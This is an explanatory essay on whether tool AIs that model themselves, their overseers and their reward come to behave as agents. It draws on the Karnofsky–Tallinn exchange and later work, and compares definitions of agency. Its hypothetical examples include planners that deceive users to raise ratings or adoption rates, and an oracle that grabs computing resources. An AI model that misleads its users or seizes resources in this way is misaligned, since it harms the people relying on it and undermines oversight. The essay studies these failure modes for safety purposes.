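# How a tool AI can come to behave as an agent when it models itself, its overseers and its reward

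## The argument and the terms it needs

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that works out answers or plans, reports them, and leaves every action to its users. The usual example is Google Maps. A person types in a destination, and the program scores possible routes on things such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. The person can follow the route, ask for a different one or ignore it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in 2011 to argue that far more capable machines could also calculate and report, and would be much safer that way than machines that carry out their own plans.

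Other writers doubted that the separation between tools and agents would hold. A very capable planning program may predict a great deal, including what people will do after reading its output. If it also ranks its outputs by their consequences, it may select the same ones an agent would, although nobody built it to act. The argument needs a handful of terms to state properly, and a few of them have gained other meanings since 2011.

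### The terms

In this argument, an agent is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world and would select different ones if those effects changed. A self-driving car turns its wheels left because that keeps it in its lane; if the lane bent the other way, it would turn them right. Text on a screen is also an output, and a system can select it for its effect on what readers do.

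Other definitions of agency exist, and engineers now mostly use one that is easier to check from outside. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. In practice, this usually means a language model plus functions it can call, such as web search. Engineers call these functions "tools", a usage unrelated to the term "tool AI".

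An oracle is a system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out that it can influence the world only through the person who asks. The definition doesn't specify why the system gives the answers it does, so an oracle can also be a tool, as Google Maps is. Karnofsky kept the two terms apart because the oracles he had read about were confined agents, either a hostile AI held in a box or an AI with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had no goal. According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom held in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle could be a tool without agency.

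A planner is a system that searches over possible plans and ranks them by a score. A score is the quantity a system uses to rank its possible outputs when it runs. For a route, it might be the expected travel time in minutes. To rank a plan that nobody has tried, a planner needs a world model, the part of the system that predicts what would follow from an event or action. Engineers today use the term in much the same way. In *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), world models simulate the consequences of possible actions before the system executes any.

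A world model can cover roads and traffic but leave out the computer that makes the predictions. If it includes that computer, it contains a self-model, which is a part that represents the system itself as a thing with causes and effects. A self-model might cover the machines the program runs on, the text it displays, and what happens when someone copies it. The overseers are the people who question the system, read its output, and can correct it or switch it off.

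The reward channel is the physical and social process that produces the signal that people use to train or judge a system. If users rate answers, the channel includes the rating button, the users who press it and the database that stores the result, all of which are part of the outside world. The score, which is easy to confuse with the reward channel, is a number that the program computes while it runs, and it may or may not depend on what happens in the channel.

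### From a telephone call to a debate

In 2011 Karnofsky was evaluating the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity that studied how to give a very powerful AI goals that humans could live with. On 10 May he spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who thought well of the institute. The transcript and the six weeks of emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contain much of the later debate in rough form. Karnofsky started from the idea that a computer able to calculate what the world would look like after various actions could report this information without acting on it. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might do harm, for example if the machine turned the planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer.

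Three days later Karnofsky reduced his idea to two lines of code. The first applies a prediction function to some data and a hypothetical action, and the second prints the result. Tallinn conceded that such a program might need no special restraints, but he thought the arrangement unstable because anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step. For example, the master program could query it for which packets to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he did not change his view of the design. On 15 May he gave the example of Google Maps, which does not drive a car unless the owner does the extra work of connecting it.

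The master program needs a person to add the part that acts, but the argument about self-models concerns a program that nobody has altered. Tallinn's second worry is more relevant to that argument. On 25 May he said the prediction function troubled him. By 22 June he was calling it "a rug" under which he and Karnofsky had swept every potential problem, because they had agreed to treat the system as generally intelligent and had put nearly all of its intelligence in that function. Karnofsky did not share this worry. He replied that a computer must be able to compare actions by estimating what each would do without taking it. People predict this way all the time, he said, and he saw no point at which evaluating a formula would interfere with the world.

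They still disagreed strongly when they stopped on 24 June. Karnofsky thought it overwhelmingly likely that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine at least as capable as people in every area) would follow the Google Maps pattern. Tallinn saw a less than 10 percent chance that the first AGI would be such a system, have no side effects and never help to create a different kind of AGI. He added that his figure would probably fall below 1 percent after he weighed further evidence.

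Tool AI had earlier been called a "Google Maps AGI" or an oracle. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern's essay on why users will want agents anyway, traces the phrase "tool mode" to a July 2011 discussion by Karnofsky. *Tool AI*, the reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where most of the debate took place, credits him with the term.

The idea reached a wider audience on 11 May 2012, when Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on that forum. His second objection to the institute was that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He described each as a two-step program that first calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's intermediate outcomes and which other actions would also produce a high P, whereas the agent executes the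 action.

Karnofsky took D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports why and how to collect it, and at most runs a few simple lookups that its programmers have approved in advance. He also claimed that programmers can write the reporting version wherever they can separate the first step from the second, and that most or all modern software permits this. He concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool unless given a reason not to.

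Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on 16 May with *Tools versus agents*. He argued that people would depend on the tool's own summaries of plans too complex for them to judge, and that the AI itself would be one of the resources those plans used. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, followed on 12 June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which objected, among other things, that the plain-English description hid most of the difficulty. In *Tools want to become agents*, a short post published on 4 July 2014, Armstrong claimed that for many goals the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent.

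### Karnofsky's loop

Karnofsky had sketched his design as code in an email of 18 May 2011. Cleaned up a little, it runs as follows:

```
score = build_score(request)
best  = none

for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if best is none or score(outcome) > best_score:
        best       = action
        best_score = score(outcome)

report(best)
```

`build_score` turns the user's request into a rule for ranking outcomes. Karnofsky imagined it would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. `predict` is the world model, which takes one action and the stored data and returns a prediction of what would happen. Karnofsky imagined it would get from data to predictions the way humans do, but on much better hardware. The data and the list of possible actions are fixed before the loop begins. `report` opens a display, similar to Google Maps,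 that breaks the winning action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Suppose someone asks for the quickest way to the airport, and the list has three routes. `predict` returns 31 minutes for the first, 27 for the second and 40 for the third. A shorter time scores higher, so the loop keeps the first route, replaces it with the second, rejects the third, and reports the second.

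Karnofsky argued that only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Yudkowsky later said the sketch left four parts unexplained: how the tool understands the user's goal, the world model, a planner that doesn't have to try every action, and the explanation to the user. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified that the display should follow a fixed procedure and not maximise a score of its own.

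Changing only the last line of the program from `report(best)` to `execute(best)` makes it an agent in Karnofsky's sense, because he distinguishes tools from agents by whether they report the result or execute it. The definition of an agent given earlier depends instead on why a system selects one output over another, so a program that ends in `report(best)` could still be an agent. Whether it is one depends on what `predict` covers and what `score` counts.

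### The argument in five premises

The writers of 2011 to 2014 never set the argument out in full. Put together from their pieces, it has five premises:

1. The system searches over possible outputs and picks one by a score.
2. Its world model represents the system itself, its overseers, the resources within reach and its reward channel.
3. The score counts effects that run through these things.
4. The search is strong enough to find outputs that make use of them.
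5. The outputs have effects, because someone or something acts on them.

The conclusion is that the system outputs what an agent pursuing that score would choose.

An invented example shows how the premises work together. A company builds a route planner that displays a route and an expected travel time, and drivers rate each trip from one to five. The engineers want satisfied drivers, so they use the expected rating as the score. The program searches over pairs of a route and a displayed time. Its world model has learned from past trips that drivers give better ratings when the trip takes less time than displayed. The fastest route takes 27 minutes. The program predicts an average rating of 4.1 if it displays 27 and 4.6 if it displays 33, so it displays 33. An agent seeking high ratings would have displayed the same number, even though no engineer told the program to mislead anyone and the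 program has no wishes about drivers.

Participants in the debate emphasized different premises. One commenter under *Tools versus agents* thought the score was decisive, because once P depends on how the operators respond to a plan, the consequences of producing the plan begin to matter. Under *Tools want to become agents*, another commenter thought a system crosses the threshold when it can model its own internal details and possible changes to them, and a third replied that no amount of self-reflection constitutes a goal. Bostrom stressed the power of the search, and a participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 16* took him to mean that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. On the premise that outputs have effects, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke observed in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that an AI in a perfect box can still affect the world in one way,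 through its answers.

The conclusion is weaker than the claim that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. A reader of Karnofsky's essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, attributed that slogan to the institute and wanted the institute to prove it as a theorem. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he did not believe it as worded. He held instead that when an advanced AI goes wrong, it makes little difference whether its designers meant it as a tool or as an agent, though he did not rule out that tools are somewhat safer. The five premises don't specify how advanced a system must be, except that its search must be good enough for the case at hand.

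The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is false, as the route planner shows. If the program looks up its times in a table, it has no alternatives to score. If its world model covers only roads and traffic, it can't predict that displaying 33 instead of 27 would change the rating. If the score counts only minutes on the road, the program may model drivers and their ratings in detail, but this won't change the displayed time, because predicted ratings don't affect the score of any output. If the search tries only accurate times, it never considers 33. If nobody looks at the screen, the displayed time can't change a rating.

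A system can still be unsafe in other ways after the conclusion is blocked. Tallinn's master program would still turn a harmless predictor into an agent, because it adds, from outside the predictor, the step that Karnofsky left out.

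## What makes a system an agent rather than a tool

The route planner that displays 33 minutes to get a better rating shows the same number an agent would. Whether the planner is an agent depends on the definition, and researchers use several that give different answers. Five cases help compare the definitions: a thermostat, an ordinary route planner that ranks routes by driving time, a chess engine, a text predictor (a language model trained only to continue human-written text), and a planner whose user carries out every plan it prints.

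### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people can predict an object's behaviour by applying the laws of physics to its parts, by assuming that it will work as its designers intended, or by treating it as a rational agent and expecting it to do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. He called the last method the intentional stance. Under his test, as Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* explain, a thing is an intentional system if this stance predicts its behaviour successfully and more efficiently than the alternatives, whether or not it really has beliefs and desires.

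The intentional stance works well for a chess engine, because an opponent can't trace the machine's electrical states but can expect it to make a good move. It also works for the route planner, and for the planner with the obedient user, because a driver can expect the quickest route without knowing the code. It is harder to apply to the text predictor. Saying that the program wants to continue the text plausibly doesn't help us predict anything more than saying that it does so. But if the text is an angry customer's letter, asking what the customer believes and wants helps a great deal in predicting how it continues. The stance fits the character in the letter better than it fits the program.

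Dennett counted the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter condition, which he called unity. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. These behaviours have no common mechanical explanation, but the goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat has only one way of reaching its temperature, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing to a description of how its switch works. The dispute is old. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), some writers class even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that such devices only behave as if they were agents.

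In Dennett's view, agency depends partly on who is predicting the system's behavior, and it comes in degrees. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* therefore recommends debating how much sense it will make to treat future AI systems as agents, rather than whether they will "be agents".

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues in some environment. An observer who has watched a system for a while asks how probable its behaviour would be under each kind of description. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

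```
P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)
```

where A is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over all the device descriptions. In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. A system then looks like an agent when a goal explains its behaviour more briefly than a list of reactions would.

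They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, they calculated that the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent. Random movement was given a 92 percent probability of being a device, but neither description fitted it well.

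They put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Their example of a game player is the policy network in AlphaGo, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. A chess engine should count as an agent for the same reason. The route planner probably does too, though by a smaller margin, since a program for finding shortest paths is itself quite short. Giving the text predictor a goal barely shortens its description. "Write what a person would probably write next" is brief, but an observer can't use it without a description of what people write, which is nearly everything the predictor contains.

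### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This is close to the definition used so far. The paper uses the example of a rock in a pipe to show why behaviour alone can mislead. If the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block the pipe, its position looks like the best possible choice for stopping the water, but the rock wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

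Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it 0.3. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse can learn this, the two chances swap and the mouse chooses left.

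This kind of adaptation isn't enough by itself, because a system might respond to a change for reasons unrelated to what its actions achieve. The experimenters therefore also break the link between the action and its consequences, again in a way the system can learn about. If the choice of direction no longer affects where the mouse ends up, a mouse that goes right to get the cheese stops responding to where the cheese is. If a system keeps responding after the link is broken, its response was not aimed at those consequences.

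The ordinary route planner fails the test at this second step. It displays a new route when it receives news that a road has closed, but it would do the same if drivers ignored the screen altogether. So although the change looks like adaptation, the program was not selecting the display for its effect on anyone's journey. The planner that maximises ratings passes the test, because if nobody saw the screen, all its options would tie and it would stop responding to changes in what drivers like.

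Kenton and colleagues imagine someone converting the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. Had its designers known about the conversion, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally can't adapt.

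An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects, and only some chess engines pass this test. An engine that searches ahead using rules it reads from a file will play differently if someone edits the file so that losing the queen wins the game. A network with frozen weights fails the test because it will keep protecting its queen until someone retrains it. A frozen text predictor also fails. Its training process would adapt it to a change in how predictions are scored, but training on a fixed collection of text would not adapt it to a change in how its words affect readers.

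### Three pillars

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fourth account, which divides agency into three "pillars". The first is affordances, the range of things a system can do to change the world. The second is goal-directedness, defined as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, other things being equal. The third is intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic if it has all three.

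A chess program is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense because it prefers winning to losing, although its affordances are limited to moves on the board. A language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but it usually becomes so when developers train it further to follow instructions and please human raters. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and get roughly what a person with that goal would have written. A thermostat has a switch and a target temperature but almost no intelligence. A route planner is harder to classify because it ranks short trips above long ones, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify whether a ranking the user requested counts as the program's preference.

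Bengio and colleagues first say that eliminating any one pillar is enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, and shortly afterwards that it is enough to eliminate agency altogether. The stronger claim follows from the definition if a pillar is removed completely. But designers can usually only shrink a pillar, and a very intelligent system with a strong goal might do a lot with a small range of actions. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept this, since they constrain two pillars in their own design for a non-agentic predictor on the grounds that agency comes in degrees.

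### Where the accounts disagree

Few of these cases come with a published verdict under every account, so many of the entries below are applications of the definitions.

| Case | Intentional stance | Agents and devices | Response to changed effects | Three pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent, just barely | Undecided | Not an agent without its designers | Almost no intelligence |
| Ordinary route planner | Agent | Agent, narrowly | Not an agent | Unclear whether it has a goal |
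| Chess engine | Agent | Agent | Agent if it searches with changeable rules; not if frozen | Agent confined to the board |
| Text predictor | Fits the character, not the program | Probably a device | Not an agent | Not an agent until someone adds a goal |
| Planner with an obedient user | Agent | Agent | Depends on whether its choice responds to the user | Affordances grow to include the user's |

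The row for the ordinary route planner matters most for the argument about tools. An observer who takes the intentional stance can predict both the ordinary planner and the rating-seeking one by assigning each a suitable goal, so both count as agents by that standard, although only the rating-seeking one misleads drivers. The test of Kenton and colleagues separates them by which effects their choices respond to. It is harder to carry out because the experimenter has to change how the world reacts to the system's choices and let the system find out about the change.

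*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. It treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that a given system generally has many interpretations as an agent. This doubt does little to weaken the five premises, because their conclusion is about which output a program selects. A misleading travel time is still misleading even if people can't agree on whether to call the program an agent.

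### The user who carries out every plan

The fifth premise was that someone or something acts on the outputs. A user who carries out every plan fully satisfies it. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the planner gains the user's affordances without any change to its code.

Users follow a tool's advice to varying degrees. Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. He also points out that route planners already change the traffic they report on, because many drivers follow their directions. If each driver gets the route that is best for that driver alone, traffic can be slower for everyone.

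Two kinds of planner also print the same plans as long as the user always complies. One ranks plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The other predicts what the user will do after reading each plan. Suppose the best plan has twelve steps, and the user starts refusing any plan with more than ten. The first planner still prints the twelve-step plan, while the second switches to one with nine steps. Only the second would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test.

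The planner and the user together are an agent in either case, because the pair changes what happens in the world to reach the goal. This raises the question of where the system ends. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has already clearly identified a system with inputs and outputs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) notes that before asking which physical systems are agents, we may need an account of how to pick out a candidate from the rest of the universe.

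Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes the variables it directly affects, their method labels those variables as decisions instead. A model that omits the planner would therefore show the user making all the choices. The method also merged a human and a robot who share the same goal into a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

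Kenton and colleagues' closest parallel to the obedient user is a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and it aims only to be accurate. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. A modeller who treats the actor as a mechanism and looks for goals only in the critic will conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world, which they call incorrect. They accept two other descriptions, one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent that has an incentive to control both the state of the world and the reward. By the same reasoning, a planner that only aims to calculate accurately may still be part of an agent.

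### Tallinn's master program

The obedient user can also be a computer program. Tallinn's "master" program needs only a few lines:

```
while goal not reached:
    situation = observe()
    step      = ask_tool("best next step towards the goal", situation)
    execute(step)
```

The goal, the observations and the ability to act all come from the loop, and the tool supplies only the answers. On 25 May 2011 Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that it was "rather trivial" to extend the tool in this way. Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely" (Karnofsky and Tallinn). He thought a loop that could only send packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a working body.

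Karnofsky's main answer relied on how people behave. He had written that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, and on 22 June he added that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that it is safe. He thought even a greedy owner would prefer to ask for superweapons and keep control of them. Tallinn had argued that competition would push rival groups to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't find it very relevant, because he expected that the first reckless person who switched on such a machine would win anyway.

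By 2026 the connection had become easy and tempting to make. Engineers now define an agent as essentially this loop with a language model inside it, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. The prompt in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), for example, presents the language model's task as playing a game about scientific discovery. Each turn, the model must give exactly one action and a prediction of the resulting state, and the surrounding program, or harness, supplies fresh observations. Commercial coding agents run a similar loop with file edits and shell commands instead of game moves.

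Karnofsky was right that the software that predicts and the software that acts could remain separate. His expectation that users would connect the two only once they were confident it was safe has held up less well. He might reply that companies have that confidence and that it is why they connect them, but if so, commercial demand has produced it much sooner than his emails suggest.

### Why people might build agents anyway

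Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools, and the first is economic. Users of a route planner want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. A tool also has to wait for a person. If a human overseer takes up half of a trading system's decision time, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. The overseer may eventually add errors as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

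Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question, which settings to train with and which experiments to run. For example, a clinical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. He adds a short proof that agents do at least as well as tools, because an agent can restrict itself to giving answers when acting wouldn't help. He concedes that the proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting.

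The argument about learning defines action very broadly. Gwern includes attention mechanisms, which let a neural network focus on some parts of its input. Selecting part of an input doesn't affect the world outside the computer, so a program can do it often and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Running experiments does affect the outside world, so Karnofsky's tool would leave them to people. That is slower, so the economic argument applies again.

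In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could match or exceed human ability in every field, even though none of them pursued an open-ended goal in the world. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents, but argued that they would not need one unified agent to get the benefits of general intelligence.

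Gwern's point about slow overseers is a weaker objection to Drexler's proposal than to Karnofsky's, because a service can take thousands of steps without asking anyone and still have a narrow task and a fixed end. A coding agent that fixes one bug and then stops is an agent by the engineers' definition, but it also fits Drexler's description of a service. Gwern and Drexler disagree mainly about whether competition will keep pushing people to give such systems longer tasks and wider permissions. Gwern thinks that pressure will always exist, even where laws or fear of disaster slow it down.

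Tallinn's loop, Gwern's two reasons and Drexler's services are all about what people will choose to build. The five premises are about what a tool will output when nobody has asked it to act or connected it to anything. Even if Gwern is right about the market, an ordinary route planner would still print the quickest route. A bounded service that ranked its displays by expected rating could still mislead drivers, even if Drexler is right as well.

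## Three ways a planner's choice can affect the world

A route planner affects the world even if nobody has connected it to anything. If a driver follows its route, the car reaches the airport after 27 minutes. Even if nobody follows the route, a driver who reads "27 minutes" on the screen might leave later, take the train or cancel the trip. The program also uses electricity and processor time to find the route, even if the driver closes the window before the answer appears.

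These effects should be treated separately because a program can account for one and ignore the others. On 24 June 2011 Tallinn listed "tapping into additional resources" and "giving manipulative answers" together as side effects that Karnofsky's tool would have to avoid. Tapping resources is an effect of the computation, while a manipulative answer affects the world through its reader. Karnofsky had said two days earlier that a prediction function only calculates, which answers the worry about resources but does not address what happens once somebody reads the result.

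### Effects of the computation

In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn proposed a test for people who think they have designed a safe oracle. They should consider what it would do if someone asked it an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP or whether a given program ever halts. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can correctly determine whether every program halts. An oracle could work on either question for a very long time, and more hardware might seem to help.

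Tallinn assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had answered the question, that it would contain powerful subsystems working towards that future, and that it might know physics better than people do. He asked designers to explain what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied the next day that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. He wasn't worried about his own design, because its prediction function would only evaluate a formula.

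Karnofsky was right about the loop as he wrote it. Given a question about P and NP, `predict` would run until it finished, ran out of memory or was switched off. It would use electricity and give off heat, but the loop never compares different ways of computing, so nothing in it would favour one that brings in more machines. Unlike Tallinn's oracle, which prefers some futures to others, Karnofsky's program only ranks actions for its user.

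Such a simple program may not be able to answer hard questions. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new programs, which they ran on a cluster of computers. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such a planner has to choose which program to run next, and perhaps how many machines to run it on. One commenter thought this kind of system would be much more effective than a chess program with a fixed search, and potentially much riskier.

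The risk depends on how the planner makes these choices. A commenter under *Tools versus agents* imagined a machine that proves theorems and receives a score of 1/T, where T is the time it takes, measured in cycles of an idealised virtual computer. Taking over a data centre would not raise its score, because faster hardware runs the same number of cycles sooner. If T were wall-clock time, a data centre would raise the score, and a machine that knew about data centres could take this into account.

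Collecting data raises a similar issue. Karnofsky kept the data set fixed, but in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he allowed that engineers could gradually give a tool more autonomy. They might let it skip a step of human review once the step clearly worked as intended. With each step they remove, the program's choices about its own computation can affect a little more of the world outside the machine.

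### Scoring plans and scoring reports

A planner can take account of its reader in its score or leave the reader out. Let U be the amount of whatever the user asked for. E[U | X] is the average amount the program expects if X happens, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The two scores are

```
plan-score   = E[U | plan carried out]

report-score = E[U | report shown]
             = sum over responses r of
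               P(r | report shown) × E[U | report shown, r]
```

Plan-scoring ranks a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, while report-scoring ranks a report by what would happen after someone reads it. Report-scoring therefore has to account for everything the reader might do, including adopting the plan, rejecting it or adopting half of it.

Suppose a hospital asks a planner how to cut waiting times, and U is the number of patient-hours saved each week. Plan A reorganises the shifts and would save 100 hours. Plan B is a new booking system that would save 60. A plan saves nothing if the managers reject it. If the planner describes A truthfully, the managers adopt it with probability 0.3, because the staff would have to work many more nights. If the description leaves out the extra nights, they adopt A with probability 0.95. They adopt B with probability 0.9.

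| Report | Chance of adoption | Plan-score | Report-score | Report-score if the model assumes a 0.5 chance for every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, described truthfully | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 50 |
| B, described truthfully | 0.9 | 60 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 30 |
| A, described misleadingly | 0.95 | 100 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 50 |

A planner that scores plans ranks A first and gives it 100 under either description. It has no reason to mislead the managers or to tell them the truth. Something else has to determine the wording, such as a display procedure that programmers wrote in advance.

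A planner that scores reports shows the misleading description of A. If it could give only truthful descriptions, it would recommend B, since 54 is more than 30. Recommending B arguably serves the managers better than recommending A, which they would probably turn down.

In the last column, the planner still uses report-scoring but has no knowledge of the managers. If its world model predicts that they adopt any plan half the time, the two descriptions of A tie at 50, and hiding the night shifts doesn't raise the score. So manipulation requires both a model of how the reader responds to different reports and a score that depends on that response. The same was true of the route planner that displayed 33 minutes.

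Yudkowsky's wiki entry *User maximization*, last edited in 2016, explains the point about scores in terms of the formula that an AI maximises. If the formula includes an interaction with the user, the designers have told the AI to optimise the user. In his example, an AI maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a constant outside the formula, the AI can raise that probability only by carrying them out better, but if they are a variable inside it, the AI can also get the user to give easier instructions. In the hospital example, the managers' response is a variable for the report-scorer until the model fixes it at 0.5.

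Under plan-scoring, the plans themselves can still involve manipulation. Yudkowsky writes in *User manipulation* that an AI has an incentive by default to influence its users whenever achieving its goal involves steps that interact with them. The hospital's planner might find a plan that saves 120 hours by falsely telling patients that they don't need their appointments, and plan-scoring would rank this plan first. But the deception would be a step in the plan, so managers could see it and refuse if the display was accurate.

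The program can also interpret "plan carried out" in two ways. The managers of a poor hospital would hardly ever buy fifty new scanners. If the program treats the purchase as a fact it has learned, it will infer that the hospital must be rich and overrate the plan. It needs to suppose that the purchase happens but keep its earlier estimate of the hospital's wealth. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong raised a related problem about plans that the AI knows people would never carry out. Such a plan has probability zero, so an average over the cases where it is carried out is undefined. Armstrong worried that the AI could then give these plans random descriptions and properties.

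### Explaining a plan to the user

Karnofsky's loop ranks each action by `score(predict(action, data))`. The same code scores plans if an action is something the user does, such as reorganising shifts, and scores reports if an action is displaying a certain text. A commenter under *Tools versus agents* noticed this ambiguity in 2012 and distinguished between producing plans in order to maximise P and producing plans that would maximise P if implemented.

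Karnofsky clearly had the user's actions in mind. He wrote that neither the calculation nor the summary was an instruction to maximise anything, so he saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary. The tool might still rank the wrong option first by mistake if it misunderstood a question.

Yudkowsky replied that `report` contained a hidden hard problem. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its reason is a search tree with billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't even check that the protein will fold as claimed. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, users will want the score to require that plans be understandable. The planner is then optimising something about the user's mind. In plain English the requirement is to describe the consequences to the user, but Yudkowsky thought a mathematical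 version would be something like "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality".

He illustrated the danger with a slightly simplified example from a forum reader, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that there is no way, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was correct, but only because the patient believed it.

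Yudkowsky used the case to show what can go wrong if the score counts the accuracy of the machine's statements to people. If the score counts only the quality of the outcome, the machine may produce a false statement that leads people to a high-scoring outcome, as in the misleading description of Plan A. If the score counts the user's happiness, the machine can raise it by persuading the user to take drugs.

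All these failures require report-scoring. A machine that ranked treatments by what they would do if the patient underwent them would have no reason to choose a frightening prediction. If its score were designed carelessly enough, it might still list the patient's death as the easiest way to end the disease, but it would show that as a plan, which the patient could ignore.

Karnofsky relied on a fixed display procedure to keep the program from optimising its report. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he made the proposal precise using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, then use fixed algorithms to print it in readable form and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, and then carry it out by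 other means. They would automate more of this process only after the program had reliably produced good policies.

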